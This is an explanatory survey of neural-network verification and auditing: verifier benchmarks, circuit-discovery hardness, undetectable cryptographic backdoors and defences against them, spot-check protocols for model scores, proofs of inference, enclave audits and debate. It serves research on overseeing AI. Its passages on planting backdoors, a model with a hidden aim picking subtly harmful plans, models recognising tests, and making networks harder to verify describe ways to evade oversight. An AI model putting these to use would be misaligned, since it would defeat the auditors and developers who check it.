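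This theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. Some have turned out to be easy, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have 300 neurons each. Early attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

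### What verification tools managed in 2026

The annual competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and its largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, from a 2022 benchmark. Some questions about this network allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

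The networks in one benchmark for vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because the designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the language models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on, is about five million times larger.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

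| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

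Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a network with tens of millions of parameters can be manageable if only five inputs vary. The success rates also don't come from a fair sample of questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes questions that a simple method could already answer.

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how its weights implement its function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A developer who did not want a network checked could presumably do the same. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the verifier α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained this way, even with 1,000 seconds for each question. In one pair of these classifiers, the wider network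 timed out more than twice as often as the narrower one (14.3% against 6.6%), although width made no difference in another pair.

The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. A tool's proof is therefore only as reliable as its code, unless someone can check the proof separately.

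### Why small circuits are hard to find

The search for circuits faces similar barriers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks with only feed-forward layers. One problem is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given limit, that reproduces the network's output on one input without the rest of the network. This problem is NP-complete. It remains hard for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

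If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which is probably harder still. Running a circuit once is enough to show that it works for a single input, but checking that it works for every input is itself a verification problem.

Weaker goals are achievable. For a given input, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit, in which only one component has to be essential. The full network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so if a researcher removes the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. With 1,000 neurons, the search can find such a step in about ten tests.

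Researchers can also easily find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. This may be one reason they find features for a concept more readily than the mechanism behind a behaviour.

Some hard questions become manageable when a particular quantity, such as the number of neurons being tested, is small. Checking whether removing any subset of ten chosen neurons changes the output on one input takes at most 2^10 = 1,024 runs, but for 40 neurons it could take about a trillion.

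The difficulty also depends on the model's structure. Refaeli and colleagues looked for the smallest set of input features that provably determines a prediction. For general networks, this can take exponentially many calls to a verification tool. If the model adds up the outputs of small networks, one per feature, the number of calls grows only linearly with the number of features. Letting a few features interact within each small network makes the problem hard again, unless the interactions are sparse.

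Researchers don't yet know whether trained networks have structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they don't, because circuits found by current methods often fail on new inputs or contain superfluous parts. Removing one component at a time is fast enough to find quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. However, the flaws in these circuits might come from poor search methods rather than from the networks. Hadad and colleagues proved that their search had found the smallest faithful circuit in some runs on a digit classifier, although that network had only 31 neurons to choose from.

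### When nobody can write the property down

More computing power would not help an auditor who cannot state the property to verify. The competition's properties are formulas about inputs and outputs. For image classifiers, the formula requires the correct class to keep the highest score as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

When no such formula exists, researchers can use another network instead. The image generators in the cGAN benchmark draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No simple formula over pixels expresses how far away the vehicle appears, so the designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The tools then prove that this estimate is close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges a picture, the proof remains valid even though the vehicle appears at the wrong distance.

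A proof that a language model gives harmless advice would have the same weakness. Researchers could attach a classifier for harmful advice and prove that it never flags the model's output, but the proof would rule out only the harms the classifier detects.

The set of inputs can be just as hard to specify. One task in the safeNLP benchmark is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing these vectors. Verification tools prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer for every vector in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the vectors or any paraphrase whose vector falls outside the box.

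For the hardest tasks, people cannot label examples reliably enough to train a classifier. Another part of the UK agenda, AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, describes a resulting risk. Suppose 1,024 research plans look equally good to reviewers, but one would make a later attack easier. A model choosing at random would pick that plan about once in a thousand times, but a model with a hidden aim could pick it every time, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with its answer.

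Requiring the plan's text to have a particular hash value (a number computed by scrambling the text) limits this freedom, but it doesn't work well on its own because the model could reword the harmful plan until the value matched. For a ten-bit hash, that would take about 1,000 attempts.

Looking inside the model could help if it showed why the model preferred a plan, but the reasons may involve concepts that people lack. Besides superhuman chess, UK AISI suggests studying this in models trained on biological data. It also asks what happens if models do much of their reasoning in latent states, passing vectors from one step to the next without turning them into words. Researchers could still record the activations, but they would have no accompanying text to help them label the features.

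Existing feature dictionaries have gaps. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises active features, so a feature for countries can stay inactive on "France" if a separate feature already covers France. An auditor who relied on the countries feature would miss that case. UK AISI also asks whether lie detectors would become less effective if developers trained models against them, and whether a capable model must use any particular internal mechanism to lie. If no such mechanism exists, a detector that works on today's models might fail on later ones.

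### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even when the property is clear and the model is small, someone may have hidden a violation. Digital signatures are one way to hide one. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes how to plant a backdoor using digital signatures. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. If one string in 2^128 is a valid signature, three million random tests have about a 1 in 10^32 chance of finding one.

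This method works for any model, but it guarantees only that the backdoor can't be detected with black-box access. An inspector with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

The guarantee that a backdoor will escape white-box inspection covers only certain training methods that use random features. In these methods, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training sets only the weights after it. The attacker replaces these numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from random numbers. The attacker can otherwise follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data. Even an inspector with the architecture, weights and training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor.

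Both results are theorems that rest on cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. They show that no efficient inspection method can work for every model, but not that an attacker can hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in a large transformer trained in the usual way.

### Defences that do not depend on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a model should multiply its input x by a constant, modulo a large prime, but gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. The user can pick a random number r, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first. If both answers are right, the difference is the right answer for x. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the chance that either one triggers the backdoor is at most two in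 a million, even if x itself is a trigger.

The user never learns whether there was a backdoor. But this method works only because the correct answers satisfy a known equation, and nobody knows a comparable equation for harmless conversation.

Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They assume that the altered function agrees with the original almost everywhere, and that the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can succeed if the original function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. The defender trains a new function on random inputs and the model's answers to them, then compares its answer with the model's on each new input. If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing it, so the new function is unlikely to learn the altered behaviour.

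Under cryptographic assumptions, this defence does not work for every function that an efficient program can compute. AISI says a central challenge is to find a natural class of functions that defenders can protect efficiently but cannot learn efficiently. For a large language model, a defence based on learning would have to learn a new function about as capable as the model itself, which would take a great deal of computation.

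Another reply is that ordinary training may be unable to produce cryptographic backdoors. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. The model must learn the rule that defines the trigger from labelled examples, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. If the rule can be learned, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can reconstruct it by running the same training.

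Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the theorem. Attackers could install the rule and defenders could reconstruct it when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar model usually lacks. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. It does give some reason to doubt that cryptographic structure would arise by accident, since ordinary training also has to learn from examples, but nobody has proved that training large models can't produce such structure.

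### Eliciting bad contexts

Auditors would like to use the information inside a model to construct inputs that make it misbehave, not just to know that such inputs exist. Irving and colleagues stated this problem in 2025 and called it "eliciting bad contexts". UK AISI hopes that a solution would let developers build training data that more closely resembles real use, making good behaviour in training more likely to continue after release.

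UK AISI suggests starting from a single prompt, looking for a change to the activations that brings out a hidden behaviour, and searching for text that produces the same activations. A related idea is to reword a test question, keeping its content, so that it no longer triggers the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

No method can work for every model if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain value. An inspector might read this rule from the weights and still be unable to construct an input that satisfies it. The rule needs no secret key, because the model only computes the hash and compares it with that value.

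Realistic models might be easier to analyse. AISI suggests treating a partly understood model as a small Boolean circuit that calls functions nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so a small circuit might be unable to hide a bad context. This is still an open question, and the functions it calls could contain the encryption instead.

### What a helper who knows the answer could supply

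A helper who already knows the answer could remove some of these obstacles, even if the auditor doesn't trust the helper. When a property fails, the helper can provide an input that violates it, and the auditor can confirm the violation by running the network once. The competition already requires tools to provide such an input when they report a violation.

When a property holds, the helper can supply a certificate that lists the cases and a bound for each one. This saves the auditor from searching for a proof, but if the proof needs 2^40 cases (about a trillion), the auditor still has to check them all. The competition does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Certificates would be especially useful now that AI systems write verification tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, mostly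 using Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but certificates would remove the need to trust its code.

A helper can also propose a circuit, which the auditor can test on one input with a single run. It is much harder to show that the circuit works on every input, or that no smaller one exists. Interactive proofs can in principle establish both claims with little work for the auditor, but an honest prover might need exponential time.

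When the property is unclear, a helper can explain an unfamiliar concept and point out flaws in a plan. The auditor can test the explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in new cases. But people, not the helper, have to decide what counts as good advice.

Anyone who holds the key to a backdoor can reveal the backdoor with one example. A helper without the key can't find such an example any more easily than the auditor can, unless it has enough computing power to break the cryptography. Proving that a model has no backdoor is harder still. A developer could rule out the attack on random features by taking the random numbers from a public source and letting the auditor repeat the training. But the auditor would have to pay for the second training run, and other kinds of backdoor, such as those planted through the training data, would still be possible.

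## Checking a model owner's claims with few evaluations

The person best placed to help an auditor is usually the model's owner, who has the weights, plenty of computing power and a strong interest in passing the audit. Interactive proofs let an auditor use the owner's work without trusting it. Researchers have designed them to check that a model achieves a certain score or that a particular model produced a particular answer.

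### PAC verification

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC (probably approximately correct) verification in 2021. It suits cases like Shafer's example of the $1,000,000 model, where the buyer should either reject the offer or get a model close to the best of its kind.

The buyer sends the seller a batch of unlabelled cases and asks for the labels. The buyer secretly knows some of the labels, so a seller who invents answers risks getting caught. According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), the buyer needs about 1/η² unlabelled cases and 1/η secretly labelled ones to measure a model's error to within η. For η = 0.02, that is 2,500 unlabelled cases and 50 secretly labelled ones, ignoring constant factors.

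### Spot-checking a reported score

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives protocols for checking a model's claimed score, whether or not a better model exists. Suppose an owner claims a model answers 90% of questions correctly. The audit should usually accept if the true figure is within one percentage point of the claim, and usually reject if it is more than three points away. Between one and three points, it may either accept or reject. The difference between these two limits is the tolerance gap, g = 0.02.

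An auditor working alone would need about 2,850 evaluations to tell an accuracy of 89% from one of 87% with a 5% chance of error either way. With the owner's help, a simple protocol moves most of this work to the owner:

1. The auditor draws on the order of 1/g² inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, grades the outputs and reports every result.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of the reported results is too far from the claim.
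4. The auditor picks on the order of 1/g results at random, repeats those evaluations, and rejects if any result differs.

For g = 0.02, the owner evaluates about 2,500 cases and the auditor about 50, ignoring constant factors. To see why so few checks can be enough, suppose the model gets 87% of the 2,500 cases right and the owner needs to report 89%. The owner has to falsify at least 50 results, or 2% of the total. The chance that n random checks miss all of them is about 0.98^n, which is 36% for 50 checks and 5% for 150. The owner must report all the results before learning which ones the auditor will repeat.

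The constants in the published proof are larger. Couteau and colleagues reserve part of the gap for sampling error, so they can guarantee only that at least g/4 of the results are false. With g = 0.02 that is 0.5%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a false result. Their formula for the number of inputs, 8 ln(2/δ)/g², gives about 74,000 when δ = 0.05. An auditor who already knows that the score is near 90% could probably use far fewer inputs.

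The researchers also designed a protocol in which the owner reports totals instead of individual results. This reduces the amount of data the owner sends, but not the number of evaluations either side does.

Many claims about models can be expressed as rates, which this method can check. Accuracy is a single rate, and so is the share of harmful answers. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision, requires four rates. Claims about small groups need more evaluations. If a group makes up 1% of users, a difference of two percentage points within the group changes the overall rate by only 0.0002, so the auditor has to run about 5,000 evaluations instead of about 50.

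Honest owners will occasionally fail the check because of an unlucky sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for scores well away from 0% and 100%, unless the two sides together evaluate a fixed fraction of all possible inputs.

### Fresh data and shared generators

The protocol reduces the number of evaluations the auditor needs, but the auditor still has to collect about 2,500 inputs. Suppose the model fails only on hard questions, and these make up 15% of real traffic instead of the acceptable 11%. A dishonest owner can grade every case truthfully and otherwise behave exactly as an honest owner would if the share were 11%. The auditor can detect the difference only from its own sample, and estimating a proportion that precisely takes on the order of 1/g² samples.

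Couteau and colleagues prove that, except for rates close to 0 or 1, halving g quadruples the minimum number of samples, no matter how much questioning is allowed. For the example above, the explicit minimum in their theorem is only about 100 samples.

The auditor can avoid gathering every input by agreeing to use synthetic data. Both sides then share a generator, a program that turns a random string into an input, such as a simulated customer's question. They take the random strings from a public source, such as a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model, so the owner can't train on the test. The owner generates and evaluates all 2,500 or so inputs, while the auditor generates only the ones it will recheck.

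Other auditors can reuse the owner's results. The number of evaluations the owner must provide grows with the logarithm of the number of criteria, so with a 5% chance of error, checking 100 criteria takes only about two and a half times as many evaluations as checking one.

With this approach, the guarantee covers only the generator's inputs. If the generator's distribution differs from real traffic by 5% in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), a model with a true score of 90% on synthetic data could score 85% in real use. The protocol does not measure this difference, and the auditor would need real data to do so.

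### When the graders disagree

The spot check treats any mismatch as a lie. That works for arithmetic, but two honest people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Couteau and colleagues therefore also consider graders whose scores differ by any amount on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

In this version, the owner splits the claimed total into two parts, the auditor picks one at random, and they repeat this until a single case is left. The auditor grades that case and rejects the claim with a probability equal to the difference between its score and the owner's. An honest owner's claim is therefore rejected only to the extent that the two graders disagree.

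If two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts on a fraction κ of cases, the usable gap shrinks from g to η = g − 2κ. The owner then needs on the order of 1/η² evaluations and the auditor g/η². With 0.5% disagreement, a gap of 0.02 shrinks to 0.01, which raises the owner's evaluations from 2,500 to 10,000 and the auditor's from 50 to 200. With 1% disagreement, the usable gap is zero and the protocol gives no guarantee. With 10% disagreement, which seems realistic for judgements about harm, g would have to exceed 20 percentage points.

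### Very rare failures

The owner's help is least useful for checking the most important failures. Couteau and colleagues note that if the owner claims a model never fails, an auditor can simply draw random samples and reject the claim at the first failure. The 3/p rule applies again, so detecting a gap of one in a million takes 3 million samples.

Spot-checking the owner's results can't reduce the number of evaluations an auditor needs. An owner who wants to hide a failure rate of one in a million has to falsify only one result in a million, and the auditor would need about 3 million rechecks to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The owner may know an input that makes the model fail but has no reason to reveal it, while a competitor might have a reason to.

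### Two competing provers

In what Canetti and colleagues call refereed learning, an auditor tries to choose the better of two models by questioning two provers. The auditor knows that one prover is honest, but not which. Their example is a researcher comparing two programs that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them.

The auditor sends both provers the same random sample of cases, and each reports the correct answers and the two models' predictions. If the reports are identical, they must be right, because one of them comes from the honest prover. If they differ, the auditor checks one point of disagreement and from then on believes the prover who was right. One laboratory experiment is enough, whereas PAC verification would need about 50 for an error of 0.02.

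The same idea can distinguish models that almost never fail. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, model A is wrong on three inputs in a million, model B is wrong on one in a million, and they never fail on the same input. A random sample of 2,500 inputs has only a 1% chance of including an input on which the models disagree. But B is right in three quarters of the disagreements, so a random sample of 30 disagreements would almost always identify it as the better model. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol in which the two provers supply such a sample and the auditor can settle any dispute about whether they chose it fairly.

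However, the honest prover may have to run both models on every possible input to find the disagreements. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of problems like SAT, Canetti and colleagues prove that a general protocol can't avoid exponential work, even if the provers can see the models' weights. That rules out the general method for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

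The assumption that one prover is honest is also strong. Canetti and colleagues suggest that two selfish provers with opposite interests may be enough. But two companies do not have opposite interests if both would benefit from hiding a flaw, such as one in a component they share.

### Committing to a model

All these protocols assume that the owner doesn't change the model. An owner could pass an audit with a carefully tested model and then give customers a cheaper one. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed attaching cryptographic proofs to benchmark results, so that anyone could confirm which model produced them without seeing its weights.

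Such proofs start with a commitment, a short string that fixes a large amount of data. A Merkle tree is a common way to make one. The owner hashes every weight, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. After publishing the root, the owner can reveal any single weight together with the hashes needed to recompute the root. For a billion weights, this requires about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. Changing a weight without changing the root would require two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find for a good hash function.

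The owner can commit to the activations from a particular run in the same way. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use this for a quick check. Their first idea was to pick a neuron at random, reveal its activation, its incoming weights and the activations that feed into it, and test whether

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

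where φ is the activation function. This failed because the traces of different models mostly became inconsistent only in late layers. Suppose a server computes every layer correctly except the last, which contains 1,000 of the network's million neurons, and makes up the outputs. A random neuron is in the last layer only once in 1,000 checks.

The proposed solution is for the client to check a path through the network. The client picks a random output neuron, tests the equation, moves to a random neuron among those that feed into it, and continues back to the input. In the example, the first step would catch the server. A more careful server could invent activations in the previous layer to match the false outputs, but these would conflict with an earlier layer. The client knows the real input, so there must be an inconsistency somewhere.

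A single path can still miss an inconsistency that affects only a few neurons. Anchuri and colleagues therefore claim only that the client can detect a server using a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. In their tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check always detected such substitutions, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. These experiments don't rule out a cleverer forgery. The check takes milliseconds to prepare, but it reveals some of the model's weights and activations.

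*TOPLOC* describes another check that takes little computation, which compares compact hashes of the model's activations. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the verifier needs a copy of the model, so the check doesn't help customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, the client can get an exact answer with little computation of its own. When the servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the part of the computation in dispute until one step is left, then checks that step. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

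### Proving every step with sumcheck

A full cryptographic proof covers the whole computation and needs only one prover. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds such a proof from the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up.

Take p(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose a prover claims that its values at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 11. The verifier can check this in two rounds:

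1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 3. The verifier sets x to 0 and 1 and confirms that 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random value, say x = 7, for which the formula gives 38.
2. The prover sends p(7, y) = 14 + 10y. The verifier confirms that 14 + 24 = 38 and picks another random value, say y = 5, for which the formula gives 64.

The verifier then computes p(7, 5) directly and gets 64, so it accepts. A prover who claimed that the sum was 12 would have to send a different line in the first round, such as 5x + 3.5. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so a random x almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, which the final check exposes. In Sable, the verifier picks from about 2^124 values, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass.

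Each round removes one variable, so 40 rounds cover a sum with 2^40 (about a trillion) terms. The entries of a matrix product are themselves sums, so a similar protocol can check the multiplications that make up most of a transformer's computation. The last step requires the value of a polynomial that encodes the weights. The prover supplies this value with evidence that it matches the commitment. Sable also replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so anyone can check the finished proof without interacting with the prover.

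The proof shows that running particular weights on a prompt, with a random seed that the server did not choose, produces exactly this reply, including where it stops. To make "exactly" meaningful, Solberg had to replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because floating-point results can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

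A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to customers for the proofs to apply, and that version is a slightly different model from the ordinary one. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and the whole-number version's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) is 8.3% higher. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored less than two percentage points lower than the ordinary ones on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

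### What the proofs cost

Anthropic released a similar prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. It produces proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the model's weights, though not its architecture. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its running times, and Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* gives those of an earlier system, zkLLM.

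| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per query | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 21 s on one thread |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |

The systems ran on different hardware, and FlashProve's time is an average over many requests. Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text.

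Solberg points out that FlashProve checks only one token per request by default and doesn't check random sampling. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but the fast program that most people would use to check replies has no such proof.

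FlashProve has the same problem with floating-point arithmetic as Sable. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. The two versions disagree at about 7% to 9% of positions, and if disagreements were independent, even a 7% rate would give a 100-token reply less than a 0.1% chance of matching throughout. A failed match therefore doesn't show that a provider swapped the model.

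*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to remove this obstacle with proofs for ordinary floating-point inference, including random sampling. The abstract reports 8 MiB proofs that take 10.1 milliseconds to check. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and such a large improvement needs confirmation from others.

Proofs of inference could fill the gap in the spot check. The owner would commit to the weights before the lottery draw and then prove the 150 answers that the auditor selects. At Sable's speed, the proofs would take about four hours on one GPU and cost about $10 for requests of 4,096 tokens. Customers could later check their own replies against the same commitment. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. The owner of a secret model would therefore need a system that hides the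 weights.

### Correct computations and harmful models

A valid proof of inference shows that a reply came from the committed weights, but those weights could still contain a backdoor that produced a harmful reply. A proved benchmark score doesn't rule out a backdoor either, and Couteau and colleagues warn that an owner can still influence the score through the choice of training data, test data or metric.

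Someone has to examine the committed weights to find out whether they are safe, but owners are reluctant to let outsiders do so. One proposal is to run the examination inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the chip records which software is running and reports this to the people relying on the enclave. The owner supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

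Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has shown that interpretability tools can run inside an enclave. It used vllm-lens, a UK AISI library that records a model's activations, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave's protections made this work 33% slower. Most of the slowdown came from vllm-lens making the CPU send instructions to the GPU one at a time, so better software could reduce it.

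GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, so the demonstration didn't test whether a developer would entrust secret weights to such a system. Pour Demain's proposed design would also let auditors steer activations and compute gradients, with controls on what data they can take out. An auditor would still need to confirm that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use, perhaps by having the enclave recompute the owner's public commitment. The quality of the auditor's tools would still limit the results.

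## Interactive proofs for tasks that rest on human judgement

The sumcheck protocol can prove that a reply came from particular weights, because that computation consists of additions and multiplications, but it cannot prove that the reply is good legal advice if the only test is what a competent lawyer would say. For tasks like this, researchers need proofs that still work when part of the computation is a person's judgement.

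### Why an opinion breaks a classical proof

In complexity theory, an oracle is a source of answers that a protocol can query but whose workings it cannot inspect. Human judgement and search engines are both examples. A contract review is then a computation that combines a lawyer's answers about each clause.

Classical interactive proofs need the whole computation written out. In sumcheck, the verifier evaluates a formula at points such as x = 7, even though x could originally only be 0 or 1. This works because each logical operation has a formula that also accepts other numbers: "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A lawyer can judge any clause in a contract but cannot judge a random point that corresponds to no clause, and nobody has a formula that extends the lawyer's judgements to such points.

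A proof system relativises if it still works when the computation can consult an oracle, or black box. The proofs behind IP = PSPACE do not relativise. This theorem states that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that it becomes false once computations can consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that UK AISI's alignment team considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

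In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way round this problem. They proved that if two provers with unlimited computing power argue for opposing claims, a much weaker judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. This result, DEBATE = PSPACE, does relativise, because the debaters narrow their disagreement down to a single step. If that step is a question to an oracle, the judge can ask the oracle directly, so nobody needs a formula for the answer.

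### A debate about a long contract

Suppose a contract has 1,024 clauses, and the task is to count those that a competent lawyer would find unacceptable. The true count is 4. One debater, the proponent, claims that it is 3, and the other, the critic, disputes this. They can settle the matter by repeated halving, a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply to computations in general:

1. The proponent gives the count after clause 512 as 2. This is correct, so the mistake must be in the second half, and the critic chooses that half.
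2. The proponent gives the count after clause 768 as 2. The true count is 3, so the critic chooses clauses 513 to 768.
3. The debaters keep halving the disputed part. After ten rounds only clause 700 is left. The proponent's count is 2 both before and after it, while the critic claims that the clause is unacceptable.
4. The judge reads clause 700 and decides.

If the final count is wrong, one half always starts with a correct count and ends with a wrong one, so an honest critic can follow the mistake to a single clause. If all the proponent's counts are right, a dishonest critic ends at a clause on which the judge agrees with the proponent. The judge reads one clause in either case.

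In a real contract, the meaning of a clause can depend on earlier clauses. The debaters would then have to state everything a reviewer needs to remember at each point, such as defined terms, and the judge would have to read that too.

The critic also has to predict what the judge would say about each clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that models learn to predict human judgements during training, so people have to answer only the question left at the end of a debate.

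### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes unlimited computing power, which real models do not have. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, on the order of T log T for a task with T steps. The judge does far less work, and the number of questions it asks people does not grow with T. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

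Cross-examination reduces the judge's work further. Each debater can question separate copies of its opponent that cannot see the rest of the conversation, so the opponent has more trouble keeping a false story consistent. The proponent then writes out the whole computation, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as random. In their example, the proponent model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, raters assess the study, and the proponent wins when the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

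Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the oracle's answers change by at most Δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most KΔ. The judge needs on the order of K² answers, so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than √T. The constants are also so large that, even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The theorem therefore describes how the required work grows but does not give a practical procedure.

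Doubly-efficient debate also applies only to tasks where the models can write out their full reasoning and people could check all of it given enough time.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can win by presenting a false argument whose flaw is too hard for its opponent to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

Suppose the proponent claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The critic can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The proponent divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the critic has no efficient way to find out which. If the critic guesses a range in every round, and the proponent divides that range into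 ten again, the chance of reaching the factor after about 300 rounds is around 1 in 10^300. If the critic reaches any other number, the judge checks it, finds that it isn't a factor, and the proponent wins.

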